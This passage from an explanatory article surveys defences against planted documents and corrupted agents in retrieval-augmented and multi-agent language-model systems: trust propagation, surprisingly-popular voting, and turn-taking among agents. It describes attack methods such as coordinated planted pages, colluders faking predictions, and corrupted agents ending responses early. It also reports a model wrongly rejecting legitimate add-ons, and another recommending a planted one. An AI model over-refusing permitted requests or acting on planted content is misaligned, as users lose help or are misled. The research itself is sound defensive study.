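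Each document gets a trust score τ between 0 and 1. The computer chooses the scores that minimise the sum of three terms:

- w(τᵢ − τⱼ)² for every pair of documents that support each other or come from the same source
- w(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² for every pair that contradict each other
- λ(τᵢ − yᵢ)² for every document that people have rated, where y is close to 1 for a reliable document and close to 0 for an unreliable one

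Here w is the system's confidence in the link, and λ sets how much the ratings count. Without the third term, replacing every τ with 1 − τ wouldn't change the total, as in the swap argument. Li and Chen likewise say that relations between documents show whether the documents agree or conflict, but not whether they are reliable.

In the pharmacy example, the four planted pages support one another and contradict the honest page. If a user marks one planted page as unreliable (y = 0), the total is zero when all four planted pages score 0 and the honest page scores 1, so one correct rating is enough to overrule the majority. But if a user wrongly marked one planted page as reliable (y = 1), all four would score 1 and the honest page would score 0. If users gave two planted pages opposite ratings, all the unrated pages would score 0.5.

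TrustPropRAG also affects which documents the language model receives, because it combines each document's trust score with its relevance before choosing the top results. If both count equally, the most relevant planted page gets (0 + 0.91)/2, or about 0.46, while the least relevant honest page gets (1 + 0.79)/2, or about 0.90. All three honest pages would rank above the planted ones. Most of the other methods filter documents only after retrieval, so they can't recover honest pages that the retriever left out.

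Li and Chen's analysis applies only if every connected group of documents has at least one rating. If nobody has rated any of the pharmacy pages or anything linked to them, the result depends on the starting scores. TrustPropRAG sets these by adding up each document's supporting links and subtracting its contradictions. With equally strong links, each planted page gets 3 − 1 = 2, and the honest page gets −4. The planted pages would therefore start with higher trust scores than the honest page, and the first two terms would not reverse this.

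The ratings can also be wrong. Li and Chen suggest using thumbs up or down on the model's answers, or even clicks, and tracing each signal back to the documents used to produce the answer. This feedback is easy to collect, but a user who asks when a pharmacy closes usually doesn't know whether the answer is right. An attacker could also use fake accounts to rate planted documents highly. Feedback from someone who has checked the facts is much more reliable.

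Li and Chen tested TrustPropRAG on three collections of 805 to 1,037 documents, with 300 questions for each. Half of the questions had planted documents that supported a false answer. They report that TrustPropRAG retrieved better documents and gave more answers that exactly matched the reference answer than the methods they compared it with. They also report that it still worked when ratings were few or partly incorrect.

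Spreading ratings correctly may have been easier in the tests than it would be on the web. Two of the collections had no information about where documents came from, so Li and Chen created artificial sources that each contained either only factual documents or only planted ones. Links between documents from the same source therefore never connected a factual document to a planted one. On a real forum, where anyone can post, an honest post and a planted one would share a source, and a rating for one could distort the other's rating.

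### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their responses. It tested the chatbots on 15 claims, and 56 of the 450 responses linked to the network's articles. NewsGuard presented the network's huge output of articles as a deliberate attempt to influence chatbots.

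In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed both the size and the cause of the effect. In their test of four chatbots, only 5% of responses repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to websites in the network, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. They found little evidence that the network had manipulated the chatbots. They think chatbots cite it mainly in "data voids", obscure subjects that reliable outlets haven't covered.

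The two percentages come from different questions and chatbots, so they don't directly contradict each other. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to have spread, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true, so its figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would see these claims. A data void also doesn't rule out deliberate planting. If no reliable outlet has covered a claim, a few articles could make up most of the relevant search results, whether or not their authors had chatbots in mind.

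### When search agents recommend planted products

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured this risk in search agents, which are language models that can run several searches before they answer. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, the researchers asked 13 models for recommendations on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They inserted invented pages into saved Google results and recorded how often the models recommended the attacker's product or service. At most three of the ten results for a search were planted.

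Models recommended the planted product in 13.4% of attacks on average. The rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows how much the type of planted evidence mattered.

| Planted evidence | Planted results, out of ten | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False evidence hidden in a page's code | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Page that seems to come from an institution | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
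| Pages that seem independent and agree | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Pages that cite a seemingly authoritative one | 3 | 37.2% | 65.9% |

In a separate test on Gemini 3 Flash, one planted page succeeded 39% of the time, two seemingly independent pages 55% and three 77%. Repeating a page from the same source made little difference, so the model appeared to respond to the number of different sources. This would be sensible if the sources were independent, but the same attacker had written all of them. Moving the planted pages up or down the search results had no significant effect, so the model apparently made little use of rank as a sign of reliability.

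The experiment doesn't show how often such attacks succeed on the real web. Chen and colleagues made the first search for each task return planted pages, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them into the results. They also used GPT-5.4-mini, one of the tested models, to judge the answers, though its judgments agreed with those of another company's model on a sample.

Instructions to examine sources and cross-check claims reduced the attacks' success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. Cross-checking has limited value when the other pages may come from the same attacker. Chen and colleagues recommend tracing where claims come from and checking whether the sources are independent.

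A model can also resist planted pages by rejecting too much. In another test, Chen and colleagues asked models for add-ons to OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. With no planted pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of ten cases, while GPT-5.4-mini gave a useful answer in all ten. When three planted pages promoted an invented add-on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused to recommend it. GPT-5.4-mini accepted it every time and gave the command to install it, although it had recommended planted products in only 0.8% of attacks in the main test.

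## Correcting a wrong majority without an anchor

Telling a search agent to cross-check its pages does little good if the agent still picks the answer that most pages support. A minority may know exactly why the others are wrong, but a vote over final answers doesn't use that knowledge. Two remedies require no known answers or trusted sources. One is to ask people to predict how others will vote, and the other is to let language models add to one another's reasoning before any of them has settled on an answer.

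### Comparing votes with predictions

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) reports that most respondents wrongly answered yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people probably remember only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state. Weighting the votes by confidence wouldn't have helped, because people on both sides were about equally confident.

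Their method also asks each person to predict how others will answer. It then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. People who think Philadelphia is the capital expect almost everyone to agree, while those who know it is Harrisburg expect to be in the minority because they can see why the mistake is tempting.

Suppose 60 of 100 people say yes and predict on average that 95% will say yes. The other 40 say no and predict on average that 80% will say yes. The average prediction across all 100 is then 89% yes and 11% no. "No" wins because it gets 40% of the votes, more than the 11% predicted.

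The method can also keep the majority's answer. Most people correctly answered "yes" when asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and the method kept that answer because "yes" got more votes than predicted.

### Why the predictions add information

Prelec and colleagues prove that no method using only votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. They treat each vote as the toss of a biased coin whose chance of landing on yes depends on the true answer. Everyone knows that chance for each possible answer, and how likely each answer was to begin with, but not which answer is true. The table shows two questions with different right answers, using the numbers from the paper's example and the average predictions that follow from them.

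| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes if yes is true | 95% | 67% |
| Share voting yes if no is true | 67% | 17% |
| Actual share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share voting yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two columns differ only in the predictions. The votes and confidence levels are the same, so any rule that uses only these must give the same answer to both questions.

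Nobody is certain which of the two possible shares of yes votes applies, so each person predicts a share between them. The actual share is at one end of that range. In a large enough group, the right answer therefore gets more votes than predicted, as long as an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false.

### Gains over a majority vote

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. Where people had also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

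The method reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. For 81% of the general-knowledge questions, people predicted a split between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% of the questions in the other studies. A prediction near 50% gives almost the same result as a majority vote, so the method could rarely change the answer.

The art study shows how a majority can be wrong even when individuals judge sensibly. Expensive works are rare, so someone seeing an unfamiliar painting has good reason to guess that it is cheap. A vote counts this shared assumption once for every voter. For a $100,000 work, the average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method needed only about 25% of the votes to classify a work as expensive.

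In simulations with ideal respondents, the method was almost infallible for large groups. It did much less well with real people. It also can't supply evidence that no respondent has, so if everything they know points towards a false answer, the surprisingly popular answer may be false too.

### Colluders can falsify the predictions

The method corrects sincere mistakes because people who make them also reveal how common they expect their answer to be. Colluders can lie about that expectation. Suppose the 60 people who say that Philadelphia is the capital are lying, and each predicts that only 5% will say yes. If the 40 honest people still predict 80%, the average prediction is 35%. "Yes" gets 60% of the votes, far more than predicted, so the method wrongly selects it.

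On easy questions, colluders don't need a majority to win. Suppose 88 honest people all give the right answer and expect 10% of the group to get it wrong. If 12 colluders give the same wrong answer and predict that 5% will choose it, the average prediction for that answer is 9.4%. It wins because its 12% of the votes exceeds that prediction, although it would lose a majority vote by 88 to 12. The colluders would win even if they made the same predictions as everyone else, as long as there were more of them than honest people expected.

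Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that someone could help an answer by understating how popular they expect it to be. They suggest paying people according to a scoring system called the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more popular than predicted. People then score best by reporting honestly, but this works only on those who care more about their score than about the result. In the example with 60 colluders, the system would also reward the colluders' false answer for being surprisingly popular, though it would penalise their predictions.

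### Using past agreement in place of predictions

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, adapted the idea to language models without asking the models for predictions. They gave several models the same large set of questions and measured how often each pair agreed. If model A said yes on 80% of the questions where model B did, a yes from B counts as a prediction that A has an 80% chance of saying yes.

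They prove that, in this setting, the right answer leads by a smaller average margin under the surprisingly popular rule than under a majority vote. They suggest this is because strong models have fewer shared biases to correct. Another likely reason is that past agreement is averaged over many questions, so it doesn't show which particular question will mislead others. A person who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can tell that a question about the state's capital will mislead others.

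Ai and colleagues therefore propose an inverse rule, based on what each model's answer would have predicted if that answer had been different. Suppose two models are always right, two others guess, and the correct answer to a yes/no question is yes. Both guessers say no a quarter of the time, which ties the vote.

- Under the surprisingly popular rule, each reliable model's yes strongly predicts the other's. The expected number of yes votes is 2.33, so two votes are fewer than expected, and the rule wrongly chooses no.
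- Under the inverse rule, the calculation uses the predictions that would have followed from the opposite answers. The expected number of yes votes is 1.67, so two votes are more than expected, and the rule chooses yes.

The inverse rule thus breaks the tie in favour of the models that usually agree with each other, which is dangerous if some models are corrupted. If the first two models always gave the wrong answer, their agreement rates would be the same, and the inverse rule would choose their answer every time. The theory excludes this case by assuming that every model does at least as well as guessing. Ai and colleagues say that one can leave out any model that does worse, but finding such a model requires some information about the true answers.

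They also use agreement rates to estimate each model's accuracy, then apply log-odds weights. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. The task in UltraFeedback is to choose the better of two responses, and the task in ARMMAN is to predict whether a woman enrolled in an Indian maternal-health programme will listen to its next phone message.

| Method | MMLU | UltraFeedback | ARMMAN |
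|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 89.32% | 72.21% | 85.24% |
| Surprisingly popular | 88.26% | 72.25% | 84.60% |
| Inverse rule | 90.01% | 73.26% | 85.78% |
| Log-odds weights | 90.37% | 73.66% | 85.78% |
| Best single model | 91.02% | 73.14% | 85.32% |

The gains over a majority vote are small but consistent. Across 16 combinations of stronger and weaker models, the surprisingly popular rule did worse than a majority vote in all 16 on MMLU, as the theory predicts, but better in 15 on UltraFeedback. Four models choosing between two answers often tie, and a rule that uses any information may do better than breaking ties at random.

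A harder test used 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models in the table had chosen the same wrong answer. A majority vote was right on 17.23% of these questions, the inverse rule on 18.66% and log-odds weights on 24.79%. Log-odds weights were still wrong on about three quarters of the questions, even though nobody had corrupted the models. The models' errors coincided only by chance or through similar training.

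### Taking turns at one piece of reasoning

*The Consensus Trap* describes a method that uses the models' reasoning as well as their answers. Five language-model agents write one response together:

1. The first agent reads the question and writes up to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words.
2. The next agent reads the question and the unfinished response, then continues from where the text stops.
3. The agents keep taking turns in a fixed order until the response is complete or reaches a maximum length.
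4. The group produces five such responses separately, and the most common final answer wins.

If a corrupted agent has made a false step, an honest one can point out the mistake, and every later agent reads the correction before continuing. Nobody has to know which agents are honest. The paper's impossibility proof covers only rules that receive final answers, so it doesn't apply here.

Turn-taking has the same limit on total output as an ordinary vote with five separate responses, but agents taking turns wrote about 9% more in one test. They also have to reread the growing text at every turn. On another model, with software that reuses earlier calculations, turn-taking was about 10% slower than voting.

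Turn length affects accuracy. In a separate test with two of three agents corrupted, average accuracy was 9.6% with turns of 10 tokens, 33.8% with 150 to 300 tokens and 32.3% with 500. Very short turns probably interrupt agents before they finish a useful step, while long ones let corrupted agents write more at a time and give honest agents fewer chances to intervene.

### When honest turns outweigh corrupted ones

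The paper gives a condition under which the shared text should improve. It assumes some measure of how far the text is from supporting the right answer. Let R be the smallest average improvement that an honest turn makes, and D the largest average damage that a corrupted turn does. A full round of turns improves the text on average if

(number of honest turns) × R > (number of corrupted turns) × D.

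With two honest agents and three corrupted ones, this means 2R > 3D, so an honest turn must do more than one and a half times as much good as a corrupted turn does harm. With only one honest agent, it must do more than four times as much. In general, the honest fraction has to satisfy

α > D/(R+D).

An honest minority can be enough if R is larger than D, but if they are equal, the condition again requires an honest majority. The condition covers only average progress over one round, so it doesn't guarantee that the final answer will be right.

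To see whether such progress occurs, the researchers ran 32 mathematics questions with three corrupted copies of Llama-3.3-70B and two honest ones. After each turn, another copy without the false instruction read the unfinished text and gave a probability for each possible answer. They tracked the log-odds of the correct answer against the answer the corrupted copies were promoting.

In complete rounds, an honest turn raised these log-odds by 0.352 on average, and a corrupted turn lowered them by 0.047. The net change per round was therefore about 2 × 0.352 − 3 × 0.047, or 0.56, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 1.8. Only 57% of rounds moved towards the correct answer.

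These figures are averages, whereas R and D are worst cases, so the experiment doesn't prove that the condition holds. The corrupted turns also did so little harm that their average damage, 0.047, could not be reliably distinguished from zero.

### Results against voting and debate

The main experiments used five language models and six sets of questions on mathematics, logic and object tracking, in which a model has to follow objects as people swap them. In each test, all five agents used the same language model. The corrupted agents received a private suggestion that a particular wrong answer was correct.

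The researchers also tested a form of debate. Each agent wrote a complete response, read all five responses and then wrote a revised one. A vote over the revised answers decided the result. In a combined version, the agents took turns writing the revised responses. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Comparison | One or two of five corrupted | Three or four of five corrupted |
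|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking against voting | +0.1 | +25.1 |
| Debate against voting | −5.2 | +4.0 |
| Debate with turn-taking against ordinary debate | −0.3 | +14.8 |

The largest gain came with Llama-3.3-70B on object tracking. With three of the five agents corrupted, voting was right 0.8% of the time and turn-taking was right 89.1% of the time. Even with four corrupted, turn-taking was right 65.6% of the time, while voting was never right.

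Ordinary debate gained much less, although it allows twice as much output. By the time an honest agent can object, three corrupted agents may have written complete arguments for the same wrong answer, and those arguments can persuade the honest agents too. Debate did better with Qwen3-30B, however, averaging 90.9% with four corrupted agents, compared with 82.7% for turn-taking.

Honest agents' success doesn't seem to depend on having the last word. With three of five agents corrupted, Llama-4-Scout was right 71.7% of the time when an honest agent wrote the last part of a response and 70.8% when a corrupted one did. The honest agents don't need to be stronger models either. In a small test with 72 questions, two honest agents with 8 billion parameters worked with three corrupted ones with 70 billion, and accuracy rose from 18.1% under voting to 86.1%.

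### The cost when most agents are honest

With one or two corrupted agents, the average change was 0.1 points, but individual results included large gains and losses. With two corrupted agents, Qwen3-30B gained 28.2 points on one set of logic puzzles. Qwen2.5-Coder fell 17.1 points on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, from 81.2% to 64.1%, and 13.3 points on another set of mathematics problems. A method that lets an honest minority influence the answer also lets a corrupted minority influence it.

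The losses were greater when the researchers replaced the suggestion with an order to choose the wrong answer. The table gives the average change from voting to turn-taking, in percentage points, over all five models and six sets of questions. The figures for the order are averages of the paper's individual results.

| Corrupted agents, out of five | Suggestion | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
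| 2 | +0.2 | −10.8 |
| 3 | +28.0 | +29.3 |
| 4 | +22.2 | +8.7 |

In the worst case, Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 99.2% to 60.9% on simple logic puzzles with two corrupted agents. Turn-taking is therefore a poor default if corrupted agents are usually in the minority. For a company that knew either two or three of its five agents were corrupted, turn-taking would be the better choice only if the chance of three was above about 27%. The researchers recommend turn-taking when a corrupted majority is plausible and ordinary voting otherwise.

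Producing more responses doesn't always help, because the final step is still a vote, and a larger vote strengthens whichever answer is already winning, as in Condorcet's theorem. The researchers tested this on Llama-4-Scout with the order. With three corrupted agents, a single shared response was right 59.3% of the time, and a vote over 40 responses was right 72.8% of the time. With four corrupted agents, going from one response to 40 lowered accuracy by 6.8 points.

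### What an adaptive attacker would change

The corrupted agents in these experiments were ordinary models given one fixed extra instruction, which some of them often ignored. When all five Llama-4-Scout agents received the false suggestion, a vote was still right on 78.1% of the object-tracking questions, so turn-taking had little to correct.

Llama-3.3-70B followed its instructions much more closely. With all five agents corrupted, it got none of those questions right. But it reached 89.1% with two honest agents, so its corrupted agents must often have continued from good reasoning when the shared text contained it. An attacker could train or program an agent not to do this.

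Such an agent could answer every correction with a false one, for example by claiming that the honest agent had misread the question. This would raise D, the harm per turn. If a corrupted turn could undo everything an honest turn achieved, D would equal R, and the method would need an honest majority again. The results for the order already point in this direction, since the gain with four corrupted agents fell from 22.2 to 8.7 points.

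An attacker could also end responses early. A corrupted agent that writes the first turn could state the false answer and finish the response before any honest agent has a turn. If a different agent starts each of the five responses, three corrupted agents could decide three responses this way and win the final vote. The company could require every agent to contribute before it accepts an answer, but a corrupted agent might still end the response at its next opportunity.

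The choice of tasks also helped the honest agents, because any competent model can check a disputed step in an algebra problem or a logic puzzle without knowing who wrote it. The researchers leave adaptive attackers, open-ended tasks, and tool-using agents to future work.

The answers to many questions can't be checked step by step. If two honest agents find that a pharmacy closes at 6 p.m. and say so in the shared text, three corrupted agents can say just as plainly that it closes at 8 p.m. Unless someone can point to further evidence, such as a photograph of the sign on the door, the agents can only count claims.
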